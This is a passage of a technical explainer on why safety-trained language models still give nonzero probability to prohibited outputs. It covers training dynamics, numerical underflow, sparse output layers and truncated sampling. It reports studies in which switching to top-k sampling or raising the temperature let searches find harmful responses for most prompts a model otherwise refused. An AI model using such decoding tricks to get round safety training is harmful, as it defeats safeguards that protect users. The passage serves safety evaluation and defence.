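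The KL penalty and softmax both keep probabilities above zero for the same mathematical reason. Ji and colleagues show that softmax gives the distribution over tokens that maximizes the average logit plus entropy. Like the KL term, entropy has an infinite slope at zero probability. So even if developers remove the KL term from the training objective, an entropy term remains implicit in the output layer.

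### Why training slows near zero

Suppose that training adjusts the logits directly to raise the expected reward, with no KL term. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for each option $a$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \mathbb{E}[r]\bigr)$$

The part in brackets is the advantage, which is the output's reward minus the policy's average reward. The gradient is the advantage multiplied by the output's probability, so it shrinks as a penalized output becomes rarer, even though the penalty stays the same.

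With two options, we can calculate how much this slows training. Let $p$ be the probability of the prohibited option, with reward $-c$, and let the acceptable option have reward 0. The gradient lowers the first logit at a rate of $c\,p(1-p)$ and raises the second at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at $2c\,p(1-p)$. A change in the gap changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives

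$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2c\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

For small $p$, this is approximately $-2c\,p^2$, and the solution is

$$p(t) \approx \frac{1}{2ct + 1/p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. One unit of time corresponds to one update at a learning rate of 1. With $c = 1$, going from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 450 time units, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. Reaching one in a million takes about 500,000. At the learning rate of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues use in their proof, that is 1.25 million updates.

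Mei and colleagues prove that this slow decay occurs with any finite number of options, given exact gradients and a learning rate of at most 1. The shortfall in expected reward eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$ and no faster. The proof assumes that training adjusts a separate logit for every option, a much simpler setup than a language model.

The starting probabilities also affect how long training takes. In one of their examples, three options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst starts at a probability of 94%. When the best option started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. The hostile prompt has a similar delay because its acceptable answers start at only 0.1%. By the two-option equation,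 they take about 500 time units to reach 50%.

Having many options slows training further. Rad and colleagues derive an equation that replaces the factor of 2 with the sum of two concentration measures, one for the good options and one for the bad. Each measure is the sum of the squared shares of probability within its group, so it equals 1 if one option has all the group's probability and 0.01 if a hundred options share it equally. With a hundred equally likely options in each group, the total probability of the bad options would at first fall a hundred times more slowly than in the two-option case.

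Restoring the KL term makes the target finite, but gradient ascent still approaches it slowly. Mei and colleagues prove that with an entropy term the policy approaches its optimum exponentially, but the guaranteed rate is proportional to the smallest probability. The KL term has the same effect because it is an entropy term plus a change to the reward. Near the optimum of the running example, the remaining error in the logit gap takes about 11 million time units to shrink by a factor of $e$. Plain gradient ascent would therefore stop far short of the formula's answer in any realistic run. Even without the KL term, $p$ would be about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ after 10,000 time units, roughly a hundred times the KL-regularized optimum.

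### How the update rule changes the rate

Rad and colleagues show that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the decay from $1/t$ to $1/t^2$, provided the checker never fails a good output. If the checker sometimes fails good outputs, the standard deviation no longer shrinks to zero and the $1/t$ decay returns.

Their result applies to groups of unlimited size. In groups of 16, the reward gap for a single prohibited response stays at about 4, so once most groups contain no prohibited responses, their probability again decays as $1/t$, although about four times faster than with plain gradients.

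A natural-gradient method measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits. This removes the factor $\pi(a)$ from the gradient, so the logit of a rare option changes at a rate that depends only on its advantage. The odds of the prohibited option then fall exponentially, as $e^{-ct}$.

The table compares how long it takes to lower $p$ from one in a hundred to one in a million. The times are for a case with two options, $c = 1$, no KL term and a perfect checker.

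| Update rule | Decay for small $p$ | Time units |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | $1/t$ | 500,000 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | $1/t$ | about 130,000 |
| GRPO, unlimited group | $1/t^2$ | 990 |
| Natural gradient | $e^{-t}$ | 9.2 |

After time $t$, natural-gradient training without a KL term has multiplied each starting probability by $\exp(rt)$ and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. This is the same exponential reweighting as the KL-regularized optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. For example, stopping after 10 time units gives the same policy as training to the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$.

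Most developers train language models with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. If the parameters were the logits themselves, a small but steady gradient would move them by about the learning rate at every step, and $p$ would again fall exponentially. But in a real network, each parameter affects many tokens and prompts, so its typical gradient size depends mostly on common outputs. The division therefore does little to amplify the weak gradient from a rare output.

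### Outputs that training never samples

The exact gradient accounts for every possible output, but a real algorithm estimates it from only the outputs it samples. When a prohibited token is sampled, the update to its logit is large, but such samples are rare, so the average gradient is small. An output with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples, so training on that many samples will usually not penalize it directly.

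Updates on other tokens still change a token's probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts from the softmax gradient for a sampled token $y$. If $y$ has a positive advantage, the update raises its logit in proportion to $1-\pi(y)$ and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. A negative advantage reverses both changes.

The direct effect on a very rare token's logit is negligible, but the token's probability also depends on the softmax denominator. Suppose a common token has probability 0.9, an alternative has almost all of the remaining 0.1, and a prohibited token has probability one in a million. Suppose also that the learning rate times the advantage is 0.1 or −0.1 in each update.

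| Sampled token | Advantage | Change in the prohibited token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Common | positive | −0.8% |
| Alternative | positive | +7% |
| Alternative | negative | −7% |
| Common | negative | +0.8% |

Rewarding the common token raises the softmax denominator, so every rare token becomes slightly less likely. Penalizing the alternative lowers the probability of rare tokens more, because most of the probability the alternative loses goes to the common token. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. If the model already produces good tokens more often than bad ones, both kinds of update tend to make unsampled tokens less likely.

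*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that raising a sampled token's logit suppresses all unsampled tokens by increasing the softmax denominator. The table's second row is an exception. When the rewarded token is the less common one, the common token's logit falls enough to lower the denominator, so the prohibited token becomes more likely. If every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, there is no update and the prohibited token keeps its probability.

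Peng and colleagues examined whether probability concentrates on the most likely token when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are trained on mathematics problems. They tracked the average log probability of the top token at each position and of the tokens ranked just below it. Under GRPO, the gap between them widened. Training only on correct responses widened it more, while training only on incorrect ones slowed the widening but did not stop it. These measurements cover plausible alternatives near the top of the ranking, so they are only indirect evidence about tokens with probabilities of one in a million.

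The suppression affects useful outputs as well as prohibited ones. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of correct solutions to 1,000 problems and checked how highly it ranked the next token of each solution. The model ranked that token first 83.8% of the time and in its top eight 97.5% of the time. A model that always picked its top-ranked token would often depart from the written solution, though some departures could also lead to correct answers.

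Wang and colleagues call the loss of rare options irreversible because an option that is never sampled no longer produces a signal that could restore it. In practice this may be true of a useful answer, but softmax still gives it a positive probability, and updates to shared parameters can make it more common again. A prohibited output can also become more common this way. Once it is too rare to be sampled, the penalty no longer suppresses it, and its probability depends on how the rest of training changes the network.

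Because outputs share parameters, penalizing one common insult may also make similar insults rarer, even if they never appeared in training. The calculations with separate logits leave out this effect, so we can't use them to predict how far a penalty on sampled outputs will spread.

### Zeros from rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a positive number that is too small underflows, meaning it becomes zero. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials. The top token's exponential is then 1, and another token's exponential underflows if its logit is far enough below the largest. Blanchard and colleagues list the smallest positive number in four common formats, which determines roughly how large this gap must be for a token's probability to become exactly zero.

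| Format | Smallest positive number | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 (16-bit) | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 17 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | $9.2 \times 10^{-41}$ | 92 |
| fp32 (32-bit) | $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$ | 103 |
| fp64 (64-bit) | $4.9 \times 10^{-324}$ | 744 |

Some hardware does not support the very smallest of these numbers, which lowers the threshold for bfloat16 to about 87.

The running example's logit gap of 14.6 gives a nonzero probability in all four formats. With the $\beta$ of 0.001 from *DeepSeek-R1* and a reward gap of 1, the optimal logit gap would be about 1,000 if a single token carried the whole penalty, and every format would round that token's probability to zero. But training is unlikely to reach that optimum because the gradients make progress slow.

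Underflow also affects individual token probabilities, and many prohibited responses consist of ordinary words. A hundred-token response with a probability of $10^{-50}$ could consist of tokens that each have a probability of about 0.32, far above the underflow threshold.

Random numbers have limited resolution too. Many programs sample a token by adding Gumbel noise to each logit and choosing the token with the largest total. In exact arithmetic, this selects each token with its softmax probability, because the noise has no upper limit. The software generates the noise as $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the noise cannot exceed about 16.6. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is about 36.7.

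A token whose logit is 20 below the top one should appear about twice in a billion draws. With the 32-bit limit, it can be chosen only if the top token's noise is extremely low, so it practically never appears. According to the documentation for JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, default 32-bit sampling is biased for events with probabilities below about $10^{-7}$. A more precise mode lowers this threshold to about $10^{-14}$ and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

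This limit can visibly change a model's output. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied language models that start from fully masked text and fill in its tokens over many steps. The generated text had an entropy of 5.17 with 32-bit sampling and 5.66 with 64-bit sampling. When they applied the 32-bit limit to 64-bit noise, the entropy fell to 5.12, which identified the limit as the cause. They found no notable problem in models that generate one token at a time. This is consistent with the warning for JAX, because losing tokens with probabilities below $10^{-7}$ would barely change ordinary measures of diversity.

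Zeros from rounding are a poor safeguard because they depend on the software settings. For example, sampling at a temperature of 2 halves all the logits before softmax. With two options, a logit gap of 20 shrinks to 10, and the less likely token's probability rises from practically zero to about one in 22,000.

### Output layers that give exact zeros

Researchers have also designed replacements for softmax that give some tokens exactly zero probability. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) introduced one family, called entmax, as an output layer for models that translate or inflect words. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, applied it to open-ended text. Entmax chooses the distribution $p$ that maximizes

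$$\sum_k p_k z_k + H_\alpha(p), \qquad H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_k \left(p_k - p_k^{\alpha}\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $H_\alpha$ becomes ordinary entropy and the result is softmax. For any $\alpha$ above 1, the slope of $H_\alpha$ at zero is finite, so a token with a low enough logit gets zero probability. A finite slope at zero also allowed chi-squared divergence to produce exact zeros when used in the training objective. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016.

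For the three scores of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities are as follows.

| Output layer | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Martins and colleagues show that entmax gives one token all the probability once its logit is at least $1/(\alpha-1)$ above every other. The required lead is 1 for sparsemax ($\alpha = 2$) and 2 for entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$, but no finite lead is enough under softmax.

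Exact zeros require a different training loss. The usual loss is the negative log probability of the correct token, which is infinite when that probability is zero. Martins and colleagues use a loss that stays finite and still raises the correct token's logit in that case, so supervised training can undo a mistaken zero. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples lacks this correction, because a token with zero probability is never sampled.

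Sparsemax and entmax layers can remove nearly all cases of a specific unwanted output. Softmax translation models sometimes give an empty translation a higher probability than the translation their search procedure finds. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) reports this for 7.5% of German-to-English examples, 29.8% of English-to-German and 31.7% of English-to-Russian. With sparsemax, the rates were 0%, 0.03% and 0%, and with entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ they were 0%, 0.2% and 0%.

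Preventing harmful responses is harder. An entmax model learns from its training data which tokens are implausible in a given context, but the next word of a dangerous instruction may be plausible. A prohibited response has zero probability only if at least one of its tokens has a logit low enough for entmax to assign it zero at that position. The network still has to learn from the penalty where to put those zeros, and the penalty applies only to responses that appear in training.

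## What does truncated sampling change?

Sparsemax and entmax create exact zeros in a model's output layer. Most deployed systems keep softmax and create zeros afterward, when a decoding rule changes the model's next-token probabilities and draws a token from the result. If the rule sets a token's probability to zero, the system cannot produce that token at that point, even though the model still gives it a positive probability. A deployed system can therefore have a smaller support than its model.

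### The decoding rules

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so every other token has zero probability. Temperature is a gentler adjustment. The software divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$\pi_T(k) = \frac{\pi(k)^{1/T}}{\sum_j \pi(j)^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one evens them out, and a lower one favors the most likely tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, but no temperature above zero gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

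Truncated sampling does. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write its general form as

$$\pi_{\text{trunc}}(k) = \begin{cases} \pi(k)/m & \text{if } k \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $m$ is their total probability. The rules differ only in how they choose $A$. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking and stops as soon as the tokens so far have a total probability of at least $p$. Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists these three together with ε-sampling, which keeps every token above a fixed probability.

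The table applies several rules to the same five tokens.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68.6% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
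| Temperature 2 | 36.4% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

With a fraction of 0.1, min-p removes every token whose logit is more than $\log 10$, or about 2.3, below the top one. The running example's optimal logit gap is 14.6, so min-p would remove the prohibited option if a single token decided whether the response was prohibited.

### Cutting by likelihood

Researchers developed truncation to improve the quality of generated text, not its safety. Hewitt and colleagues explain why it works by treating a language model as a mixture of two distributions. One is the true distribution of text, in which many words are impossible in a given context. The other is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution that gives a little probability to every word. Training encourages this smoothing because the loss would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to a word that then appeared. Truncation is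 meant to undo the smoothing by keeping only words that are possible under the true distribution.

A much simpler model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training data, illustrates the harm from smoothing. When mixed with a uniform distribution, it generated sensible text until it drew a word that the counts did not support. The previous four words then formed a sequence that was not in the training data, and the text turned into nonsense.

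*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives a condition under which a fixed cutoff removes every impossible token. If the model never underestimates a token's log probability by more than $\delta$, the possible tokens have a total probability of at least $e^{-\delta}$ under the model, so no impossible token can have more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. A cutoff at that level removes them all. For $\delta = 0.05$, the cutoff is about 4.9%, which would also remove many good words.

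Prohibited outputs, such as insults and dangerous instructions, usually do occur in ordinary text, so a truncation rule that perfectly recovered the support of that text would keep them. Truncation removes them only when they are unlikely compared with the alternatives, either because the reference model rarely produced them or because fine-tuning made them rare.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that top-p can remove a word with a probability of up to $1-p$, because more likely words may already account for $p$. After the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes everything else, including "was". In the running example, if one token decides the outcome and the acceptable option has a probability of 0.99, top-p at 0.95 would remove the prohibited option from the reference model before any fine-tuning. But after the word "The", the same rule allows more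 than ten thousand words, because GPT-2 spreads its probability widely.

Truncation gives a different result from the filtered model, which removes all the prohibited outputs and nothing else. Truncation keeps prohibited outputs whose tokens are all fairly likely, and it removes acceptable outputs that contain an unusual word.

### Concentrated and spread-out suppression

The penalty applies to the whole response, whereas truncation applies to one token at a time. A response gets zero probability if the sampler removes even one of its tokens. Truncation can therefore rule out one response and leave another possible, even if training suppressed both equally.

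Suppose a prohibited response contains a token with a reference probability of 0.5, and training suppresses that token alone by ten nats. If its log probability falls by ten nats, its new probability is $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$. If its log odds fall by ten nats, its new probability is $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, because part of that fall comes from the alternatives becoming more likely. With one main alternative, top-p at 0.95 removes the token in both cases.

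Now suppose the same ten nats are spread evenly over 20 tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.5. Each token's probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, and falls to about 0.30. The whole response is again 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model, but top-p at 0.95 keeps all of its tokens.

The table shows where the change happens, assuming one alternative at each step and counting the nats as a fall in log probability.

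| Tokens sharing the ten nats | Probability of each | Top-p, 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | removes it | removes it |
| 4 | 0.041 | removes it | removes it |
| 5 | 0.068 | keeps it | removes it |
| 6 | 0.094 | keeps it | keeps it |
| 20 | 0.30 | keeps it | keeps it |

Greedy decoding removes the response in every row, since the alternative is always more likely. Top-k never removes it here, because there are only two options.

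The 20-token response is a constructed example. At the optimum, a token's probability is multiplied by the ratio of $W$ after the token to $W$ before it, and for a large penalty $W$ is roughly the reference model's chance of ending acceptably. Spreading the reduction evenly across the tokens therefore requires that chance to fall by about 39% with each token, which can't happen if one early token determines the outcome. The chance could start at 72%, for example, then fall to 44%, 26% and so on. With $\beta = 0.1$, this also requires a penalty slightly above 1.

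Qi and colleagues found that safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens. If refusals have more than 95% of the probability at that point, top-p sampling at 0.95 may remove every harmful opening. But trained models do not necessarily reach the optimum, and a harmful opening that training has reduced only to 6% can still be sampled under the same setting.

### Why the zeros are fragile

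Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, however unlikely they are. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.9999, top-k with $k = 20$ still keeps 19 others, with a combined probability of at most 0.0001. The first token of a harmful response can still be sampled if it is one of those 19.

Greedy decoding can fail too. On the hostile prompt, the optimal policy gives prohibited outputs a total probability of 4.3%. Suppose they all begin with the same token, while acceptable outputs begin with 30 other tokens, all equally likely. Each of those 30 has a probability of 3.2%, so the token that begins the prohibited outputs is the most likely. Greedy decoding would therefore always produce a prohibited output, whereas ordinary sampling would do so 4.3% of the time. Top-k, top-p and min-p would not remove that token, because they always keep the most likely one.

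Truncation also makes the tokens it keeps more likely, since it divides their probabilities by $m$. With top-p at 0.95, the increase is at most 5.3% per step, but it compounds. A 100-token response whose tokens are all kept can be up to 169 times as likely as under the model.

The removed tokens may include the start of a refusal. If a model has begun a harmful answer and has a 4% chance of switching to a refusal, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes that chance. This matters for models that have learned to refuse at the start of an answer but not partway through, because their chance of refusing after a harmful opening may be well below 5%.

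Truncation also sets a token's probability to zero only in a particular context. The sampler recalculates the allowed set after every token, so it may remove a token after one prompt that is among the most likely after another. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also choose its decoding rule, and some hosted services let users adjust it. Turning truncation off restores the model's original probabilities without retraining, so the probability left on penalized outputs still matters even if those outputs never appear under the default settings.

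### How temperature changes the odds

When a model chooses between two tokens, sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$. If the prohibited token has odds of $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, a temperature of 1.5 increases them to about $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers them to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

At the optimum, those odds combine the reference odds with the suppression factor, so temperature affects both:

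$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T} e^{-c/(\beta T)}$$

A temperature of 1.5 weakens the penalty as much as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15, and it also weakens the reference model's preference against the penalized output. If one token decides the outcome in the running example, its odds rise about 130-fold, from $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5.9 \times 10^{-5}$.

If the software applies temperature before truncation, a higher temperature can also keep tokens that truncation would otherwise remove. In the five-token example, a temperature of 2 makes top-p at 0.9 keep four tokens instead of three. With top-p at 0.95 and only one alternative, a prohibited token that starts at 1% survives above a temperature of about 1.6, while one that starts with odds of $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ survives only above about 3.4, where most models would write nonsense.

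Top-k avoids this problem because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule with the same property. The rule sorts the logits and places the cutoff at a sharp drop near the top, measuring each drop relative to the whole range of logits. Temperature scales the drops and the range equally, so the cutoff stays in the same place. The remaining tokens' probabilities still become more even at high temperatures.

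### Measured effects on harmful output

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, compared top-k and top-p using a program they wrote to search for harmful responses that a model can produce under given decoding settings. A response counts only if its probability is at least one ten-thousandth of that of a typical response of the same length. For Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for up to ten minutes on each of 128 harmful prompts. The program found a harmful response for 24% of prompts under the default settings (a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6), and for more than 90% under top-k, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20.

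According to Lin and colleagues, the results differ because top-p can remove nearly everything except the refusal, while top-k keeps alternatives regardless of their probability. This follows from the token-level argument when suppression is concentrated at a few points. The percentages measure how many prompts have a harmful response within the limit, not how often an ordinary user would see one. The default figure is a minimum because about 70% of the searches behind it ran out of time. The program ruled out a harmful response for only 8 of the 128 prompts.

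On 30 prompts, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under others. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the default decoding rule. A simpler explanation is that training made harmful tokens unlikely everywhere and the default rule then removed them.

Top-k sampling does not make harmful responses inevitable. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. With $k = 5$, the search found harmful responses for 2.3% of prompts. In that model, even the less likely tokens mostly seem to lead to safe responses.

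#### Single tries and repeated tries

Checking whether a model ever gives a harmful response tells us little about how often it does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeated an earlier experiment on Llama 2 chat models that had found some decoding settings to be more dangerous than others. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20% under almost all settings, changing noticeably only at the highest temperatures. However, the share of prompts with at least one harmful response among the 49 rose with temperature, $k$ and $p$.

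The two results are compatible because the settings changed how the risk was distributed across prompts. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful response, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. For example, if one prompt has a 40% chance per try and another has none, the average is 20%, and 49 tries will almost certainly produce a harmful response to only the first. If both have a 20% chance, the average is the same, but 49 tries will almost certainly produce a harmful response to both.

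The same distinction helps to interpret newer measurements. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models were supposed to refuse. They identified the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each at three temperatures. At temperature 2, on average 91.9% of the sampled responses were still refusals. The table gives the share of these prompts for which at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

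| Model | Truncation | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
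| Llama-3.1-8B | p-less | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Every model used truncation, so every token in these responses survived it. The three Gemma models shared the same settings, but their rates differed by more than a factor of two, so the settings alone do not determine the rate. A response that is not a refusal isn't always harmful, because some of the refused prompts were harmless.

The result also depends on which prompts are tested. Random sampling can only reduce refusals on prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, but it could add refusals on prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding. The rise in the table is therefore consistent with the flat average that Chouldechova and colleagues found.

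Truncation removes some harmful tokens, but it also makes high temperatures usable, so harmful answers sampled there can be coherent, which is worse than gibberish. Under Llama's default top-p of 0.9, nearly all of its text at a temperature of 2 was incoherent, so Howard and colleagues switched to p-less sampling, which adapts its cutoff to how uncertain the model is.

#### When the average does move

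*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did find that the average rate of harmful responses generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k in two safety-trained reasoning models. Temperature had the largest effect, and the rate rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, the harder of the two prompt sets. The judge for this experiment, GPT-4o-mini, gave results that differed by around 10% from those of the paper's main judge, so the general trend is more reliable than small differences between settings.

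In contrast, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, the highest tested. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k and gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Decisions did become less stable, with the verdict changing between seeds on 7.8% of prompts under greedy decoding and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that less coherent text may explain the low compliance rate. That is possible, but sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation uses the model's own distribution, at which many models write coherently.

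These studies used different models, prompts and judges, so they do not establish a general effect of temperature on the average rate. The theory does not predict one either, because raising the temperature makes a harmful token more likely where it is rare and less likely where it is common.

Larsen's results also show that greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 73.4%. The likely cause is rounding on the graphics processors, which can reverse the order of the top two tokens when they are nearly tied. Some verdicts changed because the judge occasionally labeled identical texts differently.

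#### Checking for a refusal first

Howard and colleagues propose a decoding method that protects refusals without lowering the temperature for everything else. The software first generates the opening greedily and compares it with a list of known refusal phrases. If the opening matches, the software completes the response greedily, so every other response to that prompt has zero probability, apart from small variations due to rounding. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples normally.

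This works because refusals tend to start the same way. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals began with the same few words. At a temperature of 2, the method preserved an average of 98.3% of refusals, up from 91.9% without it. The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten tries fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the check missed a refusal with an unfamiliar opening. The method doesn't help when the model already answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding.

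## Does the formula explain what trained models still produce?

At common settings, the formula explains only a small part of the probability that researchers measure on prohibited outputs in trained models. Most of the rest probably comes from errors in the reward, prompts that training did not cover, training runs that stop before reaching the optimum, and networks that cannot represent it.

### Harmful answers that survive filtering

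Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tried to measure what remains after safety training and filtering. They call a training method support-preserving if every output that was possible before training is still possible afterwards:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(y \mid x) > 0$$

When rewards are finite, the KL-regularized optimum gives nonzero probability to every penalized output that the reference model could produce. But every softmax network with finite logits also gives these outputs nonzero probability, whatever its training objective, so an experiment on softmax models cannot show that the KL term is the reason they keep it. In both cases, the probability can be arbitrarily small.

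Dutt and colleagues wrapped each model in a filter that could query it up to $q$ times per prompt before returning one answer. They tested three kinds of filter:

- The black-box filter samples several answers and returns the one with the lowest risk score, based on keywords.
- The white-box filter also considers the length of an answer and a rough measure of confidence.
- The statistical-query filter spends part of its budget estimating a typical risk score, then accepts an answer that scores below a threshold.

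The prompts included cybersecurity requests framed as education or analysis, and unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. A keyword rule labeled each returned answer as harmful or safe. The table gives the range of harmful-answer rates across the three filters.

| Model | $q = 1$ | $q = 16$ | $q = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 42–45% | 28–31% | 26–29% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70B | 31–33% | 18–21% | 15–19% |
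| Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | 24–27% | 12–15% | 9–12% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that each model has a "harm floor", a positive rate of harmful outputs that persists as the filter's query budget grows. But in all nine combinations of model and filter, the rate was still falling, by 2 or 3 percentage points between 16 and 64 queries. For the largest model with the black-box filter, the curve $24\%/q^{1/4}$ gives 24%, 12% and 8.5% at 1, 16 and 64 queries, close to the measured 24%, 12% and 9%. This curve approaches zero as $q$ increases, so the data are consistent with either a slow decline toward zero or a floor.

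Their theory doesn't answer the question either. For statistical-query filters, the lower bound on the harmful rate is proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible definitions of harm and $m$ is the number of queries. This bound is positive for any fixed $m$ but shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. The more general proposition also requires the filter to return one of the model's own answers, since a filter that always gave the same harmless refusal would have a harmful rate of zero.

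The rates at $q = 64$ are too high to be explained by rare harmful outputs. If each answer independently had a 31% chance of being harmful, a filter that always recognized a safe answer would fail only when all 64 samples were harmful, which would happen about three times in $10^{33}$. A measured rate of 15% therefore means that nearly every answer to some prompts counted as harmful, or that the filter failed to recognize harmful answers. Dutt and colleagues found signs that the filter failed. Many of the remaining answers had an educational framing that the keyword score missed, or gave partial guidance alongside a disclaimer.

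### How accurate are the labels?

Keyword labels are another source of error. A harmless explanation of how to defend a website may contain numbered steps and the names of attacks, and the rule counts both as signs of compliance. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge they did not use human evaluation, so the size of this error is unknown.

Better methods make mistakes too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. The best one wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successful on one dataset and 3.9% on another. At the higher error rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give one 5.8% of the time. If the judge caught every harmful answer, a measured rate of 9% would correspond to a true rate of about 3.4%.

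Judging errors can also hide harmful outputs. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that small judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could undercount successful attacks more than twentyfold because they classified compliant answers as evasive. On one set of responses, these judges found no compliance, while larger judges and human annotators found a substantial amount. A measured rate of zero therefore doesn't establish that the true rate is zero, just as a measured rate of 9% doesn't establish that there is a floor.

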